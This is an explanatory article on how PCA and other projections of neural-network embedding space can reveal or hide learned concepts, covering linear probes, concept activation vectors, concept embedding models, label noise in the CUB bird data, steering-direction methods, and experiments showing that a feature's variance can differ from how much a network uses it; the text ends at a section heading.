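# Plotting learned concept representations: what projections of embedding space show about interpretability and reliability

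## Concept vectors, labels and the purpose of plotting them

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these networks, treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. To find out whether a network has learned a concept, such as wing colour or the truth of a statement, they often project the points onto two axes, usually by principal component analysis (PCA), and colour each point by its known label. If the colours form separate groups, they count this as evidence that the network represents the concept.

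A typical plot comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*. They trained a network to recognise bird species by way of named attributes, and then plotted its representation of one attribute, "has white wings", for a set of test photographs. Red points stand for birds with white wings. The points form two clear clusters, one with the attribute and one without. (The projection here is t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, rather than PCA.)

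The two clusters show that, for these photographs, the network computes different numbers for birds with the label and birds without it. They do not establish that the network looks at the wings, or that wing colour then helps it to name the species. Later tests have cast doubt on whether networks of this type look at the wings.

### Activations, embedding space and linear probes

A network computes in layers and can be split in two at any of them. In the notation of *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026), a function *h* turns the input *x* into a list of *d* numbers, and a function *g* turns that list into the output, so the whole network computes *g*(*h*(*x*)). The list *h*(*x*) is the network's activation at that layer for that input, and it is a point in a *d*-dimensional space called the embedding space. When two inputs have activations that are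 close together in this space, the later layers receive similar numbers for both.

The linear probe is the standard tool for reading a concept out of this space. A researcher collects activations for labeled inputs and, without changing the network, fits one weight per dimension plus a constant. The researcher fits the weights *w* and constant *b* so that *w*·*a* + *b* is, as often as possible, positive for activations *a* of inputs with the concept and negative for the others. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary through the space, perpendicular to the vector *w*. Its accuracy on inputs not used in the fitting measures how easily a linear rule can recover the concept.

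Not every concept people care about can be recovered this way. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) fitted probes for 112 bird attributes to an ordinary species classifier. The probes got 9.3% of the attribute labels wrong, while networks the researchers trained to predict the attributes got 3.1 to 3.4% wrong.

### Concept directions and concept embeddings

"Concept vector" covers two rather different objects, and papers do not always make clear which one they have plotted.

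A concept direction is a single fixed vector that a researcher fits after the network has finished training. The best-known version is the concept activation vector (CAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. In the method described in *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024), a researcher gathers positive examples, such as pictures of striped things, and negative examples, usually random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. These classifiers typically reach 80 to 95% accuracy, so the boundary rarely separates the two sets completely. A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. With either method, the dot product of an input's activation with the direction gives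 the input a score for the concept.

The two methods can give different vectors from the same examples. Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe in *The Geometry of Truth* a case in which a network encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts the probe away from the unrelated feature because this improves classification. The difference of means still points along the truth direction if the unrelated feature varies independently of truth. In their experiments, the two probes classified about equally well, but intervening along the difference of means changed the model's output more.

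A concept embedding is a vector that the network itself computes afresh for every input, because its designers built and trained it to do so. The idea grew out of concept bottleneck models, the design that Koh and colleagues studied: the network first predicts a list of human-chosen concepts, one number each, and then predicts the final answer from those numbers alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced each number with a vector, sixteen numbers long in their bird experiments. For each concept the network computes one vector *c*⁺ for "present" and another *c*⁻ for "absent", estimates from the pair a probability *p* that the concept is present, and mixes them:

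*c* = *p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻

This mixture *c* is the concept embedding, which the white-wings plot displays. When the network is confident, *p* is close to 1 or 0, so the plotted point is almost exactly *c*⁺ or *c*⁻. Separate sets of weights produce those two vectors, so we should expect some gap between confident "yes" and confident "no" inputs from the construction alone.

### What a point stands for

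Each point in Marks and Tegmark's plots is the activation for one input. They fed short true and false statements to LLaMA-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, and recorded the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. No one had trained the models specifically to encode truth, and the activation also reflects whatever else the model computes at that position. If true and false statements separate along the plotted axes, truth, or something correlated with it, accounts for much of the variation among their activations.

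The white-wings plot is narrower because it shows only each input's embedding of one concept. A model with 112 bird concepts computes 112 embeddings for a single photograph, so the same bird appears at a different place in each of 112 possible plots. The designers trained each embedding to predict its concept label, so separation by that label is much less surprising than it would be in LLaMA-2.

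A point can also stand for a whole concept vector. For example, one might fit CAVs for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" at the same layer and plot the three vectors. Nearness then means that two concepts have similar directions. Researchers usually measure this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Such a plot can suggest that a network treats stripes and zigzags as related, but it doesn't show the individual inputs used to fit the vectors or how well either vector picks out striped things.

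### What the colours stand for

Researchers choose the colours in these plots after the points are in place. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a hybrid model for comparison, whose concepts all share one block of extra numbers. The appendix plots that block for three bird attributes, and the three plots show nearly the same arrangement of points with different colouring.

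The obvious choice is the concept label, the ground-truth record of whether the concept is present in an input. In the bird data, however, these labels are assigned by species, not by picture. The data come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, in which annotators judged the attributes of each picture separately. Koh and colleagues considered these judgements too noisy and took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows have black wings in the annotations, every crow gets the label "black wings". As *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes, later work on concept models, including the white-wings paper, kept this procedure. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the voted labels with the original judgements and found that they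 agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A bird whose wings are out of sight is still labelled white-winged if its species usually is. A network can therefore score 100% on these concept labels by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, without examining the wings in the picture.

The task label is the correct final answer, here the species. Because the vote gives all examples of a species the same concept labels, colouring by concept and colouring by species are never independent in this dataset.

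A researcher can also colour the points by the model's own prediction of the concept. For concept embeddings, this comes close to checking the model against itself, because the predicted probability *p* is used to compute the plotted vector. The informative points are those where the prediction differs from the concept label.

Colouring a plot by the label of another concept is a useful control. If a plot of the "black back" embedding separates just as well when coloured by "black head", the viewer has little reason to attribute the separation to back colour. Colouring by source dataset is useful when the inputs come from several collections, such as Marks and Tegmark's sets of statements about cities, translations and comparisons of numbers, because it shows whether a gap between groups follows topic and wording.

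A made-up example shows how a correlation between labels can mislead. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, point out that birds with black heads tend to have black backs as well. Suppose that a network responds to black heads only, and that eight photographs land at these positions along the horizontal axis of a plot:

| Photograph | Position | Black head | Black back |
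|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2.3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 2.0 | yes | no |
| 5 | −2.0 | no | yes |
| 6 | −1.7 | no | no |
| 7 | −2.0 | no | no |
| 8 | −2.3 | no | no |

When the points are coloured by head, they separate perfectly, with group averages of 2.0 and −2.0. When they are coloured by back, the averages are 1.0 and −1.0, and six of the eight points sit on the expected side. This apparent effect of the back comes entirely from the head. Among the four black-headed birds, the average position is 2.0 whatever the colour of the back, and back colour makes no difference to the average for the other four either. Someone who saw only the colouring by back would probably report that the network has learned "black back" and makes occasional mistakes.

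The two labels disagree only on photographs 4 and 5. Without those photographs, the two colourings would be identical, and no analysis of the remaining six points could tell the concepts apart. Majority voting removes many such cases from the bird data. For example, a photograph of a white-winged bird with its wings hidden would distinguish a model that sees white wings from one that recognises the species, but the vote gives that photograph the same label as the rest of the species.

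### Four questions about reliability

People call a concept vector reliable when it has any of several properties, and it can have one while lacking another.

Held-out photographs from the same collection are a weak test of whether the vector tracks its concept on new data, because they share the collection's patterns and labelling. Cai and colleagues kept the same birds and replaced the backgrounds. The concept embeddings shifted noticeably, although nothing about the birds had changed, and the model's accuracy at naming species fell from 79% to about 60%. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to. Their concept embedding model agreed with the voted concept labels 95% of the time, but this accuracy depended very little on the part being visible. Blurring the relevant part lowered the model's concept scores by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, barely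 more than blurring a random patch did.

A concept vector may encode more than its own concept. A CAV named "striped" may also encode "red" if the striped examples were often red, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They test for it by checking whether examples of the other concept also score higher along the vector than examples without that concept. For learned representations such as concept embeddings, the usual word is leakage, meaning information about the task or other concepts beyond what the concept label contains. Saralajew and colleagues measured it by predicting the species from different parts of a model trained on the original per-image annotations. A linear probe on the model's concept scores reached 52%, and one on its full embeddings reached 69%. The best classifier given only the true per-image concept labels reached 37.5%. The gap is large, but it isn't an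 exact measure of leakage, because the annotations are noisy and yes-or-no labels leave out the degrees of evidence in a picture.

Another question is repeatability, or whether other examples or another training run would give the same vector. The negative examples for a CAV are a random sample, so the vector changes from one sample to the next. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Their result keeps the positive examples fixed, and those are often the scarce ones. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023), which compares CAVs from different runs by cosine similarity, warns that too few concept examples can make the vectors markedly inconsistent. For concept embeddings, a new run means training the whole network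 again. Nothing makes two networks use their dimensions in the same way, so one has to compare how the embeddings behave rather than their numerical values. A repeatable vector may still not represent the intended concept. If the striped examples are mostly red, adding more random pictures will make the vector more consistent, but it will still represent a mixture of stripes and red.

We still need to test whether changing the vector, or moving an activation along it, changes the output as expected, because a network can represent a concept without using it. Kim's method, testing with CAVs (TCAV), uses a derivative to check whether a tiny step along the CAV raises the network's score for a class. The TCAV score is the share of that class's inputs for which it does. Weaknesses in the vector also affect this score. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that TCAV scores can shift substantially with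 small changes to the concept examples, and that a concept's score includes contributions from correlated concepts.

Concept bottleneck models permit a more direct test. A person can overwrite a predicted concept and see how the final answer changes. In a concept embedding model, this amounts to setting *p* to 1 or 0. Koh and colleagues found that correcting mistaken concepts this way improved accuracy substantially. But the correction works as intended only if the rest of the network uses the concept's score to mean what the person means by it. Suppose that the score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species as a whole. The rest of the network will then have been trained to use that score as evidence about the species. Saralajew and colleagues argue that someone who inspects the beak and corrects the score is then entering a number with a different meaning from the one the network was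 trained on.

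## How a principal component plot is made

PCA sets the two axes of a plot from the positions of the points, without using their labels. Whether a concept shows up therefore depends on how much the activations vary along its direction relative to the other variation in the data. This relative variation can differ from how cleanly the network separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, and a little algebra shows by how much.

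### From activations to a flat picture

Take *n* activations *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, each a list of *d* numbers. PCA begins with centring: compute the average activation *m* and subtract it from every point, so that the cloud sits around the origin. From the centred points one builds the covariance matrix,

*C* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *m*)(*a*ᵢ − *m*)ᵀ

which is a *d* × *d* table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the single dimensions, and the other entries record how pairs of dimensions vary together. The table also gives the variance along any other axis: for a direction *u* of length 1, the variance of the points along *u* is *u*ᵀ*Cu*.

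The first principal component is the *u* that makes this number as large as possible. It is an eigenvector of *C*, meaning a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, so that *Cu* = λ*u*. The stretching factor λ, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance along *u*, because *u*ᵀ*Cu* = λ*u*ᵀ*u* = λ. Each later component is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, at right angles to all the earlier ones. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the result as new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. *PCA-Plus*, a paper on gene and protein data, gives the example of a cigar-shaped cloud, where the first axis runs along the cigar's length.

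Drawing the plot takes two dot products per point. The horizontal position of activation *a*ᵢ is *u*₁·(*a*ᵢ − *m*) and the vertical position is *u*₂·(*a*ᵢ − *m*). The explained variance of the plot is

(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

where the bottom line is the total variance, which also equals the sum of the diagonal of *C*. The other *d* − 2 directions, often thousands of them, are at right angles to the page. Two points that lie on top of each other in the plot may be far apart along any of these. The percentage also counts all variation alike, so a plot that explains 80% of the variance may be showing mostly sentence length.

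Centring matters more than it looks. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, compares the covariance matrix with its uncentred counterpart *S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*a*ᵢᵀ, called the second-moment matrix. The two differ by a single term:

*C* = *S* − *mm*ᵀ

Without centring, the average activation *m* counts as variation, and if *m* is long it dominates the first component. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) warns of this in a regression setting. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) shows that if *m* lies exactly along the first uncentred component, centring deletes that component and moves each of the others up one place with its eigenvalue unchanged. An uncentred plot can therefore waste its horizontal axis showing that all the activations lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. The same result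 applies to paired examples, discussed later.

### Why the axes of two plots do not match

If *Cu* = λ*u*, then *C*(−*u*) = λ(−*u*). Both *u* and −*u* are correct, since the data have the same variance along each, and which one the software returns depends on arbitrary details of the algorithm. A plot with the true statements on the right therefore shows the same result as its mirror image.

The arbitrary sign of a component is harmless in a plot, but it matters when someone wants to use the component as a concept direction, because the direction has to point towards the concept. Researchers then use labels to choose the sign after the fit. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) look for a direction that separates correct programs from faulty ones. They set the sign at each layer by majority rule over labelled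 examples, so that higher scores go with correct code.

Rotation causes more trouble than flipping. When two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the two eigenvectors within their plane gives an equally good pair, as *Seven confluence principles* points out in a study of atomic charges. When they are close but not equal, adding or dropping a few examples can rotate the axes a long way. If the second and third eigenvalues are close, a small change in the data can swap them, replacing one kind of variation in the plot with another.

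For these reasons, separately fitted plots can't be compared axis by axis. Suppose the first component separates true from false statements at layer 10 of a model, and the second does so at layer 20. Truth has moved down the ranking of variances, but the truth direction has not necessarily turned by 90 degrees. The comparison makes even less sense between two different models, because their dimensions need not correspond.

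Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation*, ran into the problem while building a tool for comparing fine-tuned versions of a language model. They tried drawing a line from each word's position in one model's plot to its position in the other's, but the rotation made the lines hard to read even where the real changes were minor. Their tool instead finds the ten nearest words to each word in each plot and counts how many are the same. Flips and rotations don't change this count, but it still depends on the two plotted dimensions, so a difference that both projections drop won't affect it.

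### When a concept reaches the plot

Suppose that half of the inputs have a concept and half do not, and that the concept moves activations along one axis. Inputs with the concept sit at +δ on average, inputs without it at −δ, and within each group the points scatter around their average with variance σ². The overall average is zero, so the variance along the axis is the average of the squared positions. Each position is ±δ plus some noise. Squaring gives δ², plus the squared noise, plus a cross term that averages out because the noise has mean zero in both groups. Hence

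variance along the concept's axis = δ² + σ²

The gap between the groups contributes δ², and the scatter within them contributes σ².

If everything else that varies in the data is uncorrelated with position on this axis, the concept's axis is an eigenvector of *C* with eigenvalue δ² + σ². The plot shows only the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so it includes the concept's axis only if δ² + σ² exceeds the second-largest of the other eigenvalues.

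Suppose δ = 2 and σ = 0.5, and the data also vary along two other axes, say sentence length and topic, with variances 9 and 6.25. The concept's axis has variance 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, so it is the third principal component. A plot of the first two components shows only length and topic, which account for 78% of the variance (15.25 of 19.5). When the points are coloured by concept, the two groups look thoroughly mixed because they have the same mean on both plotted axes. On the concept's axis, which the plot omits, the group means lie four standard deviations either side of zero. If the noise is normally distributed, a threshold at zero on that axis would misclassify about one in 30,000 inputs.

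Changing δ and σ while keeping the other two variances fixed shows how loosely visibility follows quality:

| δ | σ | Variance along the concept's axis | In the plot? | Errors of a threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | no | 0.003% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.50 | yes | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 6.56 | yes | 11% |
| 0 | 2.6 | 6.76 | yes | 50% |

The groups are a quarter further apart in the second row than in the first, and the plot goes from mixing them completely to separating them completely. A viewer would probably say that the network had learned the concept only in the second case, although a simple threshold is almost never wrong in either. In the third row, the groups are no further apart than in the first, and the axis enters the plot only because the representation has become noisier. The last row has no concept, only a noisy axis that happens to rank second.

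Whether a concept appears in the plot also depends on the share of inputs that have it. *Eigen selection in spectral clustering* (2020) gives the general formula for two groups of different sizes. In the notation used here, if a share *p* of the inputs has the concept, the gap contributes 4*p*(1 − *p*)δ² instead of δ². With δ = 2.5 and equal groups, the concept appeared in the plot. If only 10% of the inputs have it, the gap's contribution falls from 6.25 to 2.25 and the total variance along the axis falls to 2.5. The concept is then missing from the plot again, although the network processes each input exactly as before.

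Researchers can meet this condition by finding a network in which the concept has a larger δ, or by choosing inputs that vary less in other ways. They can directly control only the inputs, and they do. For their statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*", Marks and Tegmark used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They explain that when the numbers went down to one, features for the size of the numbers dominated the top components. Restricting the range is sensible for a demonstration, but it means that the clean separation in such a plot partly reflects how the researchers wrote the dataset. The next section covers experiments on trained networks with less tidy inputs.

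### When the concept is correlated with something else

The derivation assumed that the other variation is uncorrelated with the concept. Real datasets rarely oblige. Keep truth at δ = 2 and σ = 0.5, and keep the total variance of length at 9, but let the true statements in the dataset be longer on average, at +1.5 on the length axis against −1.5 for the false ones. Truth and length now have a covariance of 2 × 1.5 = 3, and their part of the covariance matrix is

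| | Truth | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4.25 | 3 |
| Length | 3 | 9 |

The length and truth axes are no longer eigenvectors. The first component has variance 10.45 and is tilted about 26 degrees from the length axis towards the truth axis. The other eigenvector in this plane has variance 2.80, which is less than topic's 6.25, so topic is the second component in the plot.

Along the tilted axis, the true and false statements average +2.2 and −2.2, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 within each group. The two clouds in the plot therefore overlap considerably, and a threshold at zero misclassifies 17% of the statements. A threshold on the truth axis still misclassifies only 0.003%, so a reader who concluded from the plot that the network represents truth only vaguely would be wrong. About 60% of each group's average distance from zero in the plot (1.35 of 2.22) comes from length rather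 than truth.

### Which activations to fit

So far the input to PCA has been one pool of raw activations, with their overall average subtracted. People also fit PCA to activations centred separately for each dataset, or to the differences between paired examples. Plots made in these three ways can look alike, but each shows variation in a different quantity.

When datasets are pooled, the differences between them can outweigh the concept. If statements about cities sit at +5 and statements about Spanish words at −5 along some topic axis, that gap alone contributes a variance of 25, against 4.25 for truth in the running example, and the plot will show two clusters, one per dataset. Marks and Tegmark avoid this by subtracting each dataset's own average before fitting. This removes the gap, so both axes show variation within the datasets.

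Centring per dataset has a price. It removes any evidence of whether true statements about cities and true statements about Spanish words sit at the same level. The two clouds may line up neatly after centring even though a probe whose threshold came from the cities would call every Spanish statement false. It also assumes that the datasets have the same share of true statements. If 90% of one dataset is true, its average lies at 0.8δ on the truth axis. Subtracting it leaves that dataset's true statements at 0.2δ, close to the middle, and its false ones at −1.8δ. (Marks and Tegmark built their city data with one true and one false statement per city, which avoids the problem.)

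Researchers can also pair each positive example with a negative one that resembles it as closely as possible, such as the same question with the opposite answer. They subtract one activation in each pair from the other, which cancels whatever the two share, and run PCA on the differences. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) calls this Diff-PCA and uses it to find the main direction of contrast between positive and negative prompts.

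Applying PCA to the differences between paired activations removes the shift we want to find. Write each difference as *r*ᵢ = *s* + *e*ᵢ, where *s* is the shift that all pairs share and *e*ᵢ is whatever is peculiar to pair *i*. The shared shift *s* is the average of the differences, and PCA begins by subtracting the average. Only the *e*ᵢ remain, so the first component is the direction in which the differences vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) points out the extreme case. If every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector, the concept is perfectly regular, but the differences have no variance and therefore no first component.

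The remedy is to multiply each difference by +1 or −1 at random before the fit. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, include this step in their account of the PCA method. Four made-up pairs show what it does. The first coordinate is the concept, the second is a nuisance, and the coin tosses happen to reverse pairs 3 and 4:

| Pair | Difference | Centred, no flips | Flipped at random |
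|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) |
| 2 | (4, −3) | (0, −3) | (4, −3) |
| 3 | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (−4, −1) |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (−4, 1) |

Every pair has the same difference along the concept, so centring sets those values to zero. PCA then returns the nuisance, because the variance is 0 along the concept and 5 along the nuisance. The flipped differences already average to zero, so centring doesn't change them. Their variance is 16 along the concept and 5 along the nuisance, and PCA returns the concept.

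This works in general because of Honeine's identity. Reversing a difference does not change its contribution to the second-moment matrix, because (−*r*)(−*r*)ᵀ = *rr*ᵀ. Without flips, the covariance is the second-moment matrix minus *ss*ᵀ, and subtracting *ss*ᵀ removes the concept. With flips, the average of the *N* differences shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* and is close to zero, so the covariance nearly equals the full second-moment matrix, including *ss*ᵀ. Skipping the centring step gives the full second-moment matrix directly, without flips.

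Flipping the differences restores the variance due to the concept, but does not guarantee that this variance will be the largest. In the running example, truth has δ = 2, length has variance 9 and topic has variance 6.25. If the researcher pairs true and false statements at random, the flipped differences have variances of 16.5 for truth, 18 for length and 12.5 for topic. (Subtracting two independent values doubles a variance, and the shift of 2δ adds its square.) Truth now ranks second and appears in the plot, which it did not do with the raw activations. Closer matching would reduce the length and topic variances and move truth to first place. If the researcher centres the differences without flipping them, truth has a variance of only 0.5, which is much smaller relative to the others than it was in the raw activations.

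These random flips are easily confused with choosing a sign after the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues describe centring the pair differences, taking the first component and then setting its sign by majority rule. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) centres the differences, aligns the signs of the leading components, combines them and rescales the result to the length of the average difference. If all the differences run from negative to positive, centring removes the shared shift before PCA starts, and choosing between *u* and −*u* afterwards cannot restore it. The components may still correlate with the concept, for instance because the shift is larger in some pairs than in others, but they describe how the pairs vary around the average shift, not the shift itself.

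### Fitting on one dataset and projecting another

The axes can come from a different dataset than the plotted points. One can fit *u*₁ and *u*₂ on dataset A, keep them fixed, and compute their dot products with the activations of dataset B from the same layer of the same model. Marks and Tegmark do this with the top two components of their city statements, and true and false statements in several other datasets also separate along the first component.

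Because the frozen axes were not fitted to B, separation in B is better evidence of a shared direction than clear separation in two plots fitted separately. Using the same axes also makes the signs comparable. If true statements fall on the right for A and on the left for B, the reversal is a fact about the model, whereas with separate fits it could be an artifact of the software.

Projecting B onto A's components can also reveal a concept that B's own plot hides. Let B be the running example before the correlation was added, with these variances: 4.25 for truth, 9 for length and 6.25 for topic. Let A consist of short statements of similar length on related topics, with δ = 3 for truth (variance 9.25) and variances of 4 for length and 2 for topic. The top two components of A are then truth and length. B's own plot shows 78% of its variance but does not show truth. When B is plotted on A's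 axes, true and false statements separate almost perfectly along the horizontal axis, although the plot shows only 68% of B's variance.

A failed projection is harder to interpret, because B may carry the concept along another direction, or A's first component may track something that correlates with truth only in A. A successful projection is also ambiguous, since some feature other than truth may correlate with truth in both datasets. The plot also depends on which average one subtracts from B. Subtracting A's average keeps any offset between the datasets visible. Marks and Tegmark subtract B's own average, which hides the offset.

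### Axes chosen with the help of labels

Someone with concept labels can use them to choose the horizontal axis, by taking the difference between the group means or the direction of a linear probe. In the original example, where truth came third, both directions would lie along the truth axis, and the plot would show two cleanly separated groups.

Im and Li prove that, of all fixed vectors one could add to the negative activations, the difference of means minimises the average squared distance to their positive partners. This follows because the average of ‖*r*ᵢ − *v*‖² equals the variance of the differences plus ‖*s* − *v*‖², which is smallest at *v* = *s*. The result is the defining property of an average and doesn't show what the model does with the shifted activations, but it explains the contrast with PCA, which maximises a quantity that need not involve *s*.

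Labels alone do not isolate the concept. In the earlier case where true statements are longer than false ones, the group means differ by 4 along truth and by 3 along length, so their difference points well away from the truth axis. The probe in the comparison below is linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance within the groups. Marks and Tegmark use the same correction and prove that it gives the direction logistic regression finds on average when both groups are normally distributed with equal covariance.

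| Horizontal axis | Angle from the truth axis | Errors of a threshold at zero |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 64° | 17% |
| Difference of means | 37° | 6% |
| Linear discriminant | 2° | 0.003% |

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the choice between PCA and the difference of means as a trade-off. PCA keeps the dominant variation and loses the concept when something else dominates, while the difference of means keeps the concept but mixes in anything else that differs between the two groups. The probe avoids both faults in the table, but this depends on the set-up, in which truth and length lie at right angles in the network and are correlated in the data. In Marks and Tegmark's example, an unrelated feature is not at right angles to truth, and the difference of means finds the truth direction while the probe does not. A plot along either axis looks the same in both cases, so a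 researcher cannot tell from it which case applies.

A separation between groups is also weaker evidence when the labels were used to find it. PCA does not use the labels that colour the points, but a classifier is fitted to them and, with enough dimensions, can separate even randomly labelled groups. Plots along a fitted direction should therefore show examples that were not used in the fit.

Many researchers combine the two kinds of axis. Im and Li put the candidate concept direction on the horizontal axis and the top principal component of the variation orthogonal to it on the vertical axis. When they plotted answers that do or do not show a willingness to accept correction, the difference of means and the classifier separated the two groups horizontally, but the PCA directions did not. However, their version of PCA on differences has no random flips, so this result may not apply to the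 version that Beaglehole and colleagues describe.

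## Concepts that a model has learned but the plot does not show

In the constructed examples above, a plot could miss a concept that a simple threshold recovered almost perfectly. This also happens in trained networks. To describe those cases, we distinguish three properties that people often treat as one. A concept is visible in a plot if inputs with the concept separate from inputs without it along the plotted axes. It is decodable at a layer if a linear probe fitted to that layer's activations predicts the concept label well on held-out inputs. The model uses it if changing the part of the activation that carries the concept changes the output accordingly.

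A concept that is visible in a PCA plot is nearly always decodable, because the plotted axes are linear functions of the activation and a threshold on one of them is a linear rule. But the model may not use the concept. For example, if a concept lies entirely along the first component, removing the part of the next layer's weights that responds to that component makes the output independent of the concept. The activations at the plotted layer don't change, so the plot doesn't either.

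### A network that computes two features and shows one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two known features. Each input is a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network has four layers and two yes-or-no outputs. One output gives an easy feature, the value at a single position in the list. The other gives a hard feature, the parity of four other positions, meaning whether their sum is odd. The remaining positions are noise. In the main experiments, the researchers copied the easy feature's value across four positions so that both features drew on the same number of positions. Using a single position narrowed the gap described below only slightly. The two features are statistically independent, so knowing one does not help predict the other.

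After training, the network got both features right on every test input. It computes its two outputs from the last hidden layer by a linear rule, so both features can be decoded from that layer. The researchers also measured how much of the total variance in that layer's activations can be predicted from each feature's value alone. *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), puts this share at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

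A plot of the first two principal components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Both clusters mix inputs with odd and even parity. Someone who saw only this plot would probably conclude that the network just reads off one input.

The researchers also tested the network with only the top components of its activations. With two components, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, where it stayed until they kept at least four. When they instead removed components starting from the top, accuracy on the easy feature failed first. The two components shown in the plot are therefore nearly irrelevant to the hard feature, which is half of the network's task.

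To test whether the network uses the hard feature's direction, the researchers added multiples of the difference between the mean activations for odd and even parity to the activations of test inputs. Large enough steps flipped the parity answer for every input, and only extremely large ones also changed the easy answers. The same procedure with the easy feature flipped only the easy answers. The hard feature needed a smaller step, as the variances suggest. Variance grows with the square of the gap between the groups, so a tenfold difference in variance means the hard groups are only about a third as far apart (√10 ≈ 3.2).

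Adding more easy features pushed the hard one, parity, into later components. The researchers trained networks on parity together with one to four easy features and plotted the first six components. Parity separated along the third component with one easy feature, the fourth with two, the fifth with three and the sixth with four. It never appeared in the first two. t-SNE plots showed parity quite clearly when there were few easy features, but with four, a viewer without the labels would have had trouble noticing it. Lampinen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in realistic networks, where hundreds or thousands of features may contribute to the output.

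### Why the hard feature gets so little variance

The order of learning partly explains why the easy feature has more variance than the hard one. The network learns the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. The easy feature's variance keeps growing long after the network has learned it, and grows fastest while the network is improving on the hard feature. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and then added the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance. Training on the easy feature first changed little, since the network learns it first anyway.

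The rest of the gap comes from the number of ways to compute parity. A network can build it from several intermediate quantities, such as "at least one of these two inputs is on" and "both are on", and different choices produce different activations. The variance of these quantities is part of computing parity, but the parity label doesn't predict it. So the researchers repeated the measurement with a separate marker for each of the 16 patterns of the four inputs, which captures every function of them. The gap remained large when both features were trained together, but it vanished when the hard feature was trained first, and the hard inputs sometimes explained slightly more variance than the easy ones. This correction requires knowing in advance which inputs matter and how they combine, which nobody knows for a concept in a language model.

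Rarity also lowers the variance a feature explains. In another experiment, the network computed every feature perfectly, but features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The paper attributes this to learning, because rare features receive fewer updates. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since two groups of unequal size contribute less variance than two equal groups the same distance apart.

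Simple features don't always have the most variance. In convolutional networks trained to name an object's colour, texture and shape, colour had the most variance and was the easiest of the three to learn. In ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, shape had the most, although they too learned colour first. When the task used two-way instead of ten-way classifications and the images included other objects, colour and texture had more variance than shape in the ResNets. In the small networks, a common training method called dropout reversed the bias towards simple features under some optimisers once training had fully converged. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, features that the model had to output earlier had more variance. All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and the data are synthetic. The results show that a feature's variance can differ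 from how much the network uses it, but we can't predict from them which concepts a plot of a large model will miss.

### The same bias in regression and similarity analysis

Other methods that treat variance as importance have the same problem. The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues addresses neuroscientists, who often use regression to compare a model's activations with brain recordings. In the two-feature network, predicting the activations from the easy feature alone would explain over half of the variance, and adding the hard feature would raise that figure by only about five percentage points. Without the hard feature, the account leaves out one of the network's two outputs, but a researcher could easily dismiss the gain as minor.

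Representational similarity analysis compares two systems without matching up their dimensions. For each system, the researcher computes the distances between the activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two sets of distances. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained on only the easy feature and very different from one trained on only the hard feature. Networks trained on only the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to each other. In a further comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs, although the easy-feature networks cannot do the hard tasks at all. The earlier paper found much the same pattern with cosine distance, which depends less directly on variance.

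### Features that a model uses but a probe cannot read
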